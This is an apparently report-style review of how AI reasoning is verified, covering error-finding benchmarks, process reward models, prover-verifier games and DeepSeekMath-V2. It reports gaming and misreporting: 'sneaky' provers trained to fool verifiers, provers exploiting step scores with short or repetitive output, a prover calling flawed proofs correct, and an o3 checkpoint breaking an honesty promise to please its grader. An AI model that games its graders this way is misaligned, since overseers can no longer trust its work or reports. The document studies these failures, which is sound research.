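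The verifier has access to the prover's count but not the physician's. If the prover reports 24 supporting signs and the true number is below 16, at least nine reports must be false. The verifier can therefore use random checks when the reported margin is wide, and have the physician check all 30 signs when it is narrow. Random checks don't save any work on the close cases, which are probably the ones where people most want a second opinion.

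The signs may also be less independent than they look. Ten of them might come from one blood sample. If the laboratory mislabelled that sample, the physician would misread all ten signs, and random checks would still confirm the prover's report because they only compare the report with what the physician says. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda, says it is hard to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, and warns that human biases are strongly correlated across judges and over time.

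The agenda also predicts that most practical computations will have at least one unstable point, such as the initial interpretation of the problem. In our example, the choice of which 30 signs to consider could be one. A treatment plan based on the diagnosis may have another, because missing a single drug allergy can make the plan dangerous no matter how strong the other evidence is.

A legal claim is often unstable throughout. To win damages for negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused their loss, and each of these depends on further findings. Suppose a claim needs all 20 of its findings to succeed. If the prover misreports one, a verifier that checks 19 of them, chosen at random, has a 5% chance of missing the error.

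Asking more people about each finding doesn't reduce the verifier's work. Suppose we put each of the 20 findings to 99 lawyers and take the majority answer, which gives 1,980 answers in all. A dishonest prover can reverse one finding by misreporting as few as 50 answers, or 2.5%. The verifier then needs almost 120 random checks to have a 95% chance of catching a misreported answer. With 120 questions, the verifier could have asked six lawyers about every finding. The extra lawyers may make each finding more reliable, but the number of checks still grows with the number of findings.

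Random checks save much more work when each finding depends on a lot of evidence. Suppose a claim needs ten findings, each based on what most of 1,000 documents show, and the prover would have to misreport at least 300 documents to reverse any one finding. Checking 13 random documents per finding, or 130 in total, would catch a false finding with 99% probability. A full check would cover 10,000 documents.

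Someone still has to work out which findings are necessary. If the prover does this, it can present a necessary finding as just another document among thousands, where random checks will almost certainly miss it.

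## Tests of error finding: can models locate the wrong step?

Checking a few steps saves work only if the checker judges them correctly, and checking every step requires many more correct judgements. To measure how well models do this, researchers ask experts to mark the mistakes in written solutions, then see whether a model finds them. In some tests the model must find the first wrong step, in others it must judge every step, and in others it judges only the solution as a whole. Judging the whole solution is easiest, because a verifier can be right to reject a flawed solution even if its reason is wrong.

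### From school problems to olympiad proofs

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiads. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution until three of them agreed. A verifier had to identify the same step or classify the solution as error-free. Its score was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a verifier that passed every solution would score zero.

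OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest, at 87.9, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. On the hardest set of problems, o1-mini found the first error in 75% of the flawed solutions and accepted 92% of the sound ones. In that set, 52% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained an error, compared with 3.5% of such solutions to the grade-school problems.

Zheng and colleagues also tested models trained to score steps without writing out any reasoning. One of them, Math-Shepherd, scored 31.5 after training on automatic labels that estimated how often each step led to a right final answer. A model of about the same size scored 56.5 after training on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. Automatic labels cost much less than human ones, but they give a good label to a wrong step that often leads to a right answer.

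ProcessBench soon became too easy. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that most of the reasoning models they tried scored above 90 at judging whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error. They thought this was because the solutions came from older models, which make more elementary mistakes.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test. It contains 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems were open-ended, so a verifier couldn't just compare final answers. 52 annotators, mostly with graduate degrees, labelled all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake. Grading a solution took about 90 minutes, and reviewing it took another hour.

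Verifiers that had done well on the older ProcessBench did very badly on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify, where it located the first error in about 1% of the flawed solutions.

### Missed errors and false alarms

Pandit and colleagues also asked each verifier for a verdict on every step, and rejected a solution if the verifier flagged any step in it. The results for five of the models were:

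| Verifier | Wrong steps missed | Correct steps flagged | Flawed solutions accepted | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3% | 5.5% | 20.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 41.1% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% | 79.7% | 2.4% |

Weak verifiers fail by approving nearly everything. GPT-4.1 has the fewest false alarms in the table, but only because it rarely objects to anything.

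GPT-5, the strongest verifier, misses about a fifth of wrong steps but accepts only 6% of flawed solutions. This is partly because the annotators also counted every step built on a mistake as wrong. A flawed solution therefore has about five wrong steps on average, and the verifier needs to flag only one to reject it. The published rates imply that GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but that its first flag was on the original mistake in only 107. In the other 41, it either flagged a correct step or missed the original mistake and flagged a later step that depended on it. Those flags were enough to reject the solutions, but they are less useful to someone who has to repair them.

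GPT-5's false alarms reject fewer sound solutions than their overall rate suggests. The average solution has about nine steps, so about 58% of sound solutions would pass if the false alarms were independent, but 86% did. Many of the false alarms must therefore be in flawed solutions, perhaps because GPT-5 flagged a step shortly before the real mistake. Even so, an argument of about 200 steps, made by joining 22 sound solutions, would pass only about 3% of the time.

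GPT-5 found more errors when asked for a verdict on every step. It located 107 of the 158 first errors this way, compared with 99 when asked only for the first wrong step, and it rejected fewer sound solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved even more with step verdicts, but several weaker models got worse. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the format makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the steps.

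*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested six models on accepting or rejecting olympiad-level proofs that people had already graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of the three prompts demanded a strict step-by-step evaluation. With that prompt, most models missed almost no errors, but they rejected so many sound proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27%.

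Naik and colleagues suspect that a verifier checking a proof step by step can miss how a later part resolves an apparent problem. But their prompt was also stricter than the others, which may have caused the false alarms. Hard2Verify's annotators were strict too, which would make a strict verifier look better on that benchmark.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. Wu and colleagues told their annotators to tolerate a flaw that two or three sentences could fix. They describe a solution that assumed a = b when minimising an expression, because the problem treats a and b symmetrically. It later asserted without proof that other values give larger results. The answer was right, but their verifier rejected the step with the assumption. A strict examiner would agree, while a working mathematician might ask for another line of justification. So false-alarm rates from different tests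 are hard to compare.

### Tests from 2026

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models probably miss fewer errors. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on two new sets of proofs with expert-verified labels. The model again had to name the first wrong step or say that the proof was correct. It was right on 72% of 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory, and on 75% of 200 university problems.

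Wang and colleagues then combined the model with Lean. Their system works in four stages:

1. The model splits the proof into small moves, and records what the proof has established and what it still has to show before and after each one.
2. It gives every move a quick suspicion score between 0 and 1, then selects the earliest move above 0.6 and a few moves before it.
3. It turns each selected move into a precise claim and translates most of these claims into Lean.
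4. It compares the translation with the original claim, and counts Lean's result as evidence only if the two match closely enough.

The third stage has to keep each claim small. If a proof goes from A to B and then from B to C, Lean may find its own route from A to C even though the written step from A to B is wrong. The fourth stage scores the translation by

√(premises × conclusion) × overall match,

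where each part is between 0 and 1. A translation that drops half the premises but is otherwise perfect scores 0.71. One that reverses an implication gets a low overall match, which lowers the whole score however well the separate parts match.

With this system, accuracy rose to 81% on the olympiad problems and 84.5% on the university ones. The system uses a little compute to check every step and much more to check a few, so it is partly selective. The gain depends on being able to state a step in Lean, which nobody can do for most steps in a legal opinion.

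Specialised training can also make a model fairly good at judging whole proofs. The 32-billion-parameter version of *ProofVerifier* (2026) averaged 82.4% on a human-labelled test set. Barkallah and colleagues built a stricter test from the First Proof problems and their expert referee reports. A verifier gets credit only if it locates the error and explains what is wrong.

### Summarising first, then checking

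Reasoning models write long chains of thought with dead ends, repeated calculations and assumptions that they later drop. Checking all of this takes a lot of work, and many of the errors don't matter because the model later abandons them. Wu and colleagues introduced the Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV) in December 2025 as a compromise. Another model first rewrites the chain of thought as a short solution, usually of about seven steps, that keeps only what contributes to the answer. OPV then checks this solution step by step and identifies the first error.

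Experts labelled about 40,000 of these summaries to train OPV. To save labour, Wu and colleagues ran the current version of the verifier several times on each solution and sent the experts mostly solutions on which its verdicts differed.

OPV checks every step of the summary, so it covers only the parts of the original reasoning that the summary keeps. Wu and colleagues first tried the summaries that reasoning models write by default, but found that they left out crucial steps. These omissions can cause false alarms, because shortening a sound argument may leave a gap in it.

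The opposite problem, where the summariser repairs a flaw without saying so, may be worse, because the verifier then sees a better argument than the prover made. This is a real risk because the summariser's instructions require a solution with no logical gaps but forbid adding anything new.

The main test, OPV-Bench, doesn't measure either problem, because experts labelled summaries of the solutions and not the original chains of thought. It contains 2,202 summarised solutions to problems from school to undergraduate level. Three experts judged each one, and a solution counted as flawed if at least two of them marked errors within two steps of each other. OPV identified the right step, or correctly reported no error, in 71.9% of cases, compared with 61.0% for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. OPV scored 83.1 and Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 76.3 on detecting whether a solution contained any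 error, using a measure that combines the share of accepted solutions that are sound with the share of sound solutions accepted.

OPV had much more trouble with undergraduate problems than with school ones, rejecting 27.5% of the sound undergraduate solutions but only 6.7% of the sound school solutions. It also accepted about 18% of the flawed undergraduate solutions. When the researchers gave it the standard answer, that figure fell to about 4%, while OPV rejected sound solutions just as often as before. A mismatch with the standard answer is strong evidence of an error. Non-verifiable domains have no standard answer to compare against, so the 18% figure is more relevant to them.

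Wu and colleagues also ran OPV on 674,000 mathematical solutions from a widely used training set that had been filtered only by final answer. It flagged 53,700 of them in at least six of eight checks. People reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and confirmed the problem in 44, which implies that at least 7% of the whole set is flawed. Two of the other six were sound solutions with poor summaries.

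Another experiment used OPV's verdicts to weight a vote among 64 attempts at each problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. The weighted vote was right 73.3% of the time, 6.7 percentage points more than an unweighted vote. But none of these experiments ran OPV on the full chains of thought, so they don't show how much using summaries raises or lowers accuracy.

### Outside mathematics, with the answer in hand

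*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered more fields, with 3,989 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One model, QwQ-32B, answered all of them. Two annotators and a reviewer decided whether each response agreed with the reference answer. The verifier also received the reference answer and gave a single verdict on the whole response, so the test doesn't show whether the verifier could find a wrong step.

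Even when verifiers were given the correct answer, their accuracy varied widely by subject. In the runs where they read the full response, Qwen2.5-14B was right 91% of the time in physics but only 55% in biology. The most accurate verifier overall, a model trained specifically to mark answers, still rejected 46% of the correct mathematics responses. These runs limited each verdict to eight tokens, so the verifiers had no room to reason. Still, the results suggest that a verifier's error rates in one science may not apply to another.

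### Does more thinking help?

Pandit and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning effort, which determines how much a model writes before it answers. High effort raised gpt-oss-120B's score on the step-verdict task from 61 to 75, and gpt-oss-20B's from 60 to 71. GPT-5 improved by about 12%. But taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B barely helped, as we would expect if the quick verdicts tend to miss the same errors.

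More reasoning mainly made the newer models that Naik and colleagues tested more consistent. Every model became more likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. Accuracy didn't always improve, and the highest balanced accuracy in the study came from Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort.

Varying a verifier's prompts may be more useful than making a single prompt stricter. Naik and colleagues found two common ways for a verifier to miss an error: it repeats the flawed argument and approves it, or it supplies the missing justification itself. One of their prompts uses the second tendency by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is substantial. With a set of 12 varied prompts, gpt-oss-120B identified 137 of 140 reasoning errors, compared with 108 for the strictest single prompt. GPT-5 Mini had written the descriptions of these errors with the help of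 the official solutions, and the researchers checked only 15 of the descriptions by hand.

Rejecting a proof whenever any of these prompts objected would cause too many false alarms. Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set of 12 checks, some of them repeated, and accepted a proof if at least eight approved it. On one of the three collections of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the frontier models scored with a single prompt. But the method needs 12 model calls per proof.

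### Judging one's own work

Evidence is mixed on whether models are worse at finding their own errors than those of other models. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may just be harder to find. Both models approved correct steps more often in their own work. Gemini wrongly flagged 7% of its own correct steps and 15% of GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to find for all three models, including Claude itself.

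Pandit and colleagues also compared the number of steps each model got right when solving a problem with the number it judged correctly afterwards. The second number was usually higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because if seven of a solution's ten steps are right, a verifier that approves every step also judges seven correctly. Any real ability to spot errors should therefore put it ahead.

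Using a different model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, studied when a second model of the same size is enough. They gave it a question and the first model's answer, and measured how surprising it found the answer. For an answer of T tokens, where the second model gives token t a probability of p_t, the surprise is

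exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t).

For example, when a Llama model wrongly said that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability. For a one-token answer, a probability of 1% gives a surprise of 100, and a probability of 80% gives 1.25.

The score is the chance that a random wrong answer is more surprising than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the average score was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The size of the second model's advantage in accuracy made no detectable difference. The best results came from pairing models of the same size but from different families, such as a Qwen model checking an OLMo model, which reached 0.90.

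On TriviaQA, where models produce facts themselves, a stronger verifier did help. Pairs with a large gap in accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. A verifier the same size as the model it checks may lack the same facts, and then it doesn't rate a wrong answer as unlikely. One pair with almost equal accuracy scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

The closest task to checking steps was GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The average score there was only 0.62, and a stronger verifier had no clear advantage. Having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the final answers worked much better, scoring 0.90. This comparison is hard to make with treatment plans, because two plans can differ in many ways and both be good. Gorbett and Jana tested only models of up to eight billion parameters and never used a verifier less accurate than the model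 it was checking.

### Errors that the tests leave out

Nearly all of these results come from mathematics, where experts can usually settle whether a step is right. Even there, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed, even with reference solutions. Among the flawed solutions they kept from the hardest set, the first three annotators agreed less than half the time. The measured rates therefore apply to errors that experts can find and agree on, and a verifier may do much worse on the rest.

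Omissions are also hard to include in a test of individual steps. According to the instructions for Hard2Verify's annotators, a proof that omits a whole case has no particular step to mark as wrong.

The solutions also came from models that were trying to solve the problem, so their mistakes were accidental. None of these models had been trained against the verifier that judged it. A prover trained that way could learn to leave the kind of gaps that the verifier fills in itself instead of flagging them.

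## Training experiments: rewarding steps and training against a verifier

A developer can use a verifier's scores to select attempts or to train the prover. In selection, the prover writes many attempts at a problem and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the prover. Training is a much harder test of the verifier, because a prover that trains for long enough will probably come across mistakes that the verifier scores highly.

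### Step labels from people

Uesato and colleagues tried both in 2022, on school word problems. People marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step, and compared it with an outcome reward model trained only on whether the final answers were right.

For selection, the prover wrote 96 solutions to each problem. For training on step scores, it wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the highest-scoring one, and repeated this until it reached an answer. It then learned to imitate the finished solutions. The last column below gives the share of right answers whose solutions contained at least one wrong step.

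| Training of the prover | Method of selection | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

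Most of the improvement came from selection. Training on step scores then reduced wrong answers slightly more but made no clear difference to the reasoning. The people who checked the reasoning often disagreed (the 3.8% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 7.1%), so the last four figures in that column are too close to tell apart.

The outcome reward model did surprisingly well. Its predictions agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, perhaps because a wrong step is the best clue to a wrong answer in such easy problems. The process reward model started as a copy of it, since there were too few step labels to train one from scratch. Some reward model was still necessary, because when the prover trained directly on final answers and a majority vote selected its answers, 12.1% of its right answers had flawed reasoning.

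Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. They mostly showed labellers incorrect solutions that the current process reward model rated highly, because the model must have scored at least one step in each too highly. In a simulation, this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. To score a whole solution, they multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct.

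GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the difference between them may not be due to step labels alone. In a smaller experiment where both trained on the same solutions, the model trained on step labels did better at every amount of data.

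The advantage also carried over to 234 new exam questions, some in chemistry and physics, where the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%. This is modest evidence that a step checker trained on mathematics can work in nearby fields. But all of these questions had answer keys. Lightman and colleagues also deliberately left the prover untrained, so their results only cover selecting among its solutions.

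### Step labels from continuations

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual way to label steps automatically. A language model takes the solution up to and including a given step and finishes it several times, and the step's label is the share of these attempts that reach the right answer. To save computation, one system uses binary search to find the first error, so a 200-step solution needs about eight of these estimates instead of 200.

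*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used step labels made without human annotators to train a prover and to select solutions. Training on its step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on school word problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Selecting among the trained model's solutions raised accuracy further, to 89.1% and 43.5%.

But these labels measure the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is valid. In the example with x + 9 = 4, most continuations from the backwards subtraction would reach |x| = 5, so that step would get a nearly perfect score. A correct first step in an olympiad problem could score close to zero, because the model that continues it rarely solves such problems.

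*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of training labels on ProcessBench. Human labels gave the best results, followed by labels from a language model acting as judge and then labels from continuations, even though the human-labeled dataset was the smallest and the continuation-labeled dataset was the largest.

A better judge still depends on verified answers. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge by reinforcement learning, but its step labels come from verified final answers, so nobody could produce such labels for a legal opinion.

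### Helpful and sneaky provers

In the experiments so far, the verifier stayed fixed while the prover learned, but in a prover-verifier game the two take turns learning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran such a game at OpenAI with GPT-4 family models and school word problems. The verifier's initial training usually took about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

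Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles, chosen at random for each problem. The helpful prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and get a high score from the verifier. The sneaky prover earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and get a high score.

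In the early rounds, the sneaky prover soon found wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones. Those solutions became training examples for the next verifier, and the sneaky prover needed more training to succeed as the rounds went on. The verifier's robustness also depended on its size relative to the prover's. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, after the first round separately trained attackers found no weakness within 8,000 training steps. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, some attacks worked until round 4.

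The verifier could also be too small or too large. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't become more robust, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, but they hadn't tuned these runs carefully.

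OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also tested whether solutions that a small model could check were easier for people to check. Seventy-five contractors made about 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. When the prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from a less heavily trained prover. After the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those from before training. In a smaller pilot study with design flaws, people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds.

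The helpful prover's solutions were easier to read, but its accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training on correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid it by using two models. One trains only to solve problems, and the other, a "translator", turns the solutions into a form that a weaker verifier can check.

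The game is good evidence that a verifier can become more robust by training on its own failures. But the verifier scored whole solutions rather than steps, and 45 seconds is very little time to check a solution. More importantly, the trainer needs an answer key to decide which solutions to reward the helpful and sneaky provers for. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less relevant where correct answers are too hard or expensive to get.

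### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained without answer keys. The model writes proofs in ordinary language and checks them without a reference solution.

They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of a proof's problems, followed by a score. If the experts' score was s and the verifier's was s′, its reward was

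1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it used the required format.

The verifier could earn the full reward under this formula even when the error it reports doesn't exist. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its third step divides by a number that might be zero. If the verifier misses this, invents an error in the seventh step and scores the proof 0, it still earns the full reward of 1. The score is correct, but anyone who uses its critique to repair the proof will waste time on the seventh step.

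Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. The new reward was the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so an analysis graded 0 for inventing an error earned no reward. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. The true improvement may be smaller, because the meta-verifier that gave these grades was also used to train the verifier.

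Next, the verifier's scores became the reward for training the prover. At first, the prover tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues responded by making it write a self-assessment after every proof. For correctly formatted work, the reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-assessment.

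The verifier supplies the proof score, and the self-score is accurate to the extent that it matches. The last factor is the meta-verification grade. Here is what the prover earns in four cases, if that grade is 1:

| Proof score from the verifier | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof is flawed, the prover gets a higher reward for reporting the flaw than for claiming the proof is correct, and the highest reward for fixing it. But the reward depends on the verifier's assessment rather than on whether the proof is actually correct. If the verifier misses a flaw, the prover gets the full 1.00 for confidently presenting a wrong proof.

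The verifier in this system reads the whole proof but doesn't quite check every step. Its instructions ask it to discuss the key steps and any doubtful ones, and it gives a single score at the end. It also looks for problems that a verdict on each step can miss. A proof with a severe omission scores 0, and a proof that cites a paper must also prove the result it cites.

As the prover improved, it wrote flaws that the verifier often missed on a single reading, and experts needed more time to label them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling as follows:

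1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, several meta-verifications vote on whether the problem is real.
3. If enough analyses that gave the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a genuine problem, it gets 1. Researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human labellers completely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but don't give an error rate.

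The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the same score as OpenAI's experimental model from four months earlier. It solved four from China's 2024 national olympiad and got partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on DeepSeek's verifier being right. Shao and colleagues also report that their prover beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. That comparison is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's verifier marked the proofs and only DeepSeek's prover had been trained to score well with it.

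To get the competition results, the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses. It then paired each of the best 64 proofs with eight analyses to write 512 revised proofs. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passed all 64 checks. If each revised proof also gets 64 analyses, the full 16 rounds take more than half a million analyses for one problem.

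Every problem that the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its own work. So the verifier seems to have been fairly sound when run 64 times, even against a prover trained on its scores. But the test covered only 24 problems, all from competitions, and Shao and colleagues don't report how often the verifier misses errors or raises false alarms.

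### Who checks the verifier?

In DeepSeek's system, the meta-verifier checks the verifier, and experts check the meta-verifier by grading a sample of analyses. The researchers didn't add another layer because judging a reported error is easier than finding one. A mathematician who reads "step 3 divides by zero when n = 2" can test that claim without studying the rest of the proof.

The automatic labelling handles false alarms much better than missed errors, because meta-verification applies only when an analysis reports a problem. If every analysis overlooks a flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier trains on it as an example of a correct proof. Running more analyses doesn't help if they all miss the same kind of flaw. Training could even reinforce this blind spot, because the prover earns full reward for proofs that contain such flaws.

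Two successors from 2026 rely more heavily on outside checks. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a verifier with 35 billion parameters on proofs already assessed by experts. Its meta-verifier rewards each analysis according to how well it agrees with the experts' findings, so it can also penalise an analysis that misses an error the experts found. The finished system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight checks, which, as usual with stricter rules, causes more false alarms. The system scored 82.1 on a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

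*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean as the outside check. Lean labelled every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, and a verifier was trained on those labels. Once trained, the verifier reads such proofs directly, without Lean. With the same training method and budget, verifiers trained on these labels beat those trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels on four of five tests.

Some of that advantage may come from training on proofs instead of short competition answers. The wrong steps also all came from Claude, Anthropic's model, so a verifier trained on them may not recognise other kinds of error. *LeanPRM* suggests extending the approach to open-ended tasks that contain parts an exact checker can verify, such as code with tests or simulations in science. A legal opinion may contain a few such parts, like dates and sums, but an exact checker can't verify most of its steps.

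In practice, the chain of checkers ends at an answer key, Lean or human experts, and only the experts are available in a non-verifiable domain. DeepSeek's experience suggests that they could label far less than all of the work, because a model can find possible errors for them to confirm. But someone would still have to check a sample of the accepted work from scratch to learn how many errors the verifier misses.

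### What training does to step scores

A process reward model can be good at finding errors and still work very badly as a training reward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on Lightman and colleagues' labels. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best earlier result for a model of this kind. When they used it to train a small mathematics model in the standard way, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the small model's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

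Cheng and colleagues blame the usual way reinforcement learning assigns credit, which gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores. Suppose a solution has three steps of preliminary thinking, each scored 0.8, followed by a wrong calculation scored −0.9. The steps get credit of 1.5, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.9. Training therefore makes the first two steps more likely and the calculation less likely, so the prover learns to think about the problem without solving it.

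To remedy this, they use the minimum score. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. In the example, all four steps get −0.9, so the whole attempt becomes less likely. This suits reasoning better, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof however good the others are. It also stops the credit from growing with length, whereas summing the scores would give 160 for 200 steps that each score 0.8.

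With the minimum, the same prover averaged 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 it reached when trained on final answers. It needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. But the step scores failed here too at around update 270, when the prover turned to very short, irrelevant responses and the scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. This happened in every run that relied on step scores alone.

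Giving the trainer answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3, but nearly all of that gain came from one of the five tests. On the other four, all three methods averaged between 45 and 46. Two other models also did best when trained this way, by two or three points. Stability is probably the more reliable benefit, which suggests that a small number of trustworthy answers can keep a learned verifier useful for longer.

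Training on the mixture could still fail. In a run that gave the step scores twice the usual weight, the prover began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer check still marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The process reward model didn't detect the problem either, because its labels marked whether steps were right and its training data contained no such repetition.

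These were small models from early 2025, and a verifier that reasons in writing may be harder to exploit than one that outputs only a number, as DeepSeek's results suggest. Still, *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process reward models as the main reward because provers exploit their systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step verifier brings back the weakness that automatic checks had removed. It replaces the verifier with a program that checks each step's input and output against declared types. Such a program can check that a step produced a date where one is required, but not that the date is correct.

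### Learning what the grader wants

In the cases above, the prover's work visibly got worse. A prover may also learn to aim for the grader's approval while its work still looks good. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to do the task behave identically whenever the grader is right. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught two copies of the same model different things about the grader by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.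 If the copies then differ in the direction the grader rewards, the model gives more weight to the grader's preferences than to its developers'.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version also followed the grader's preferences more than the early one did across 14 coding tests about harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks.

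This is fairly strong evidence that the training made the model more sensitive to its beliefs about what the grader rewarded. But the evidence comes from one training run and a narrow range of coding tasks, and the size of the effect varied between tests. The documents also described an automatic code grader, not a verifier that reads arguments.

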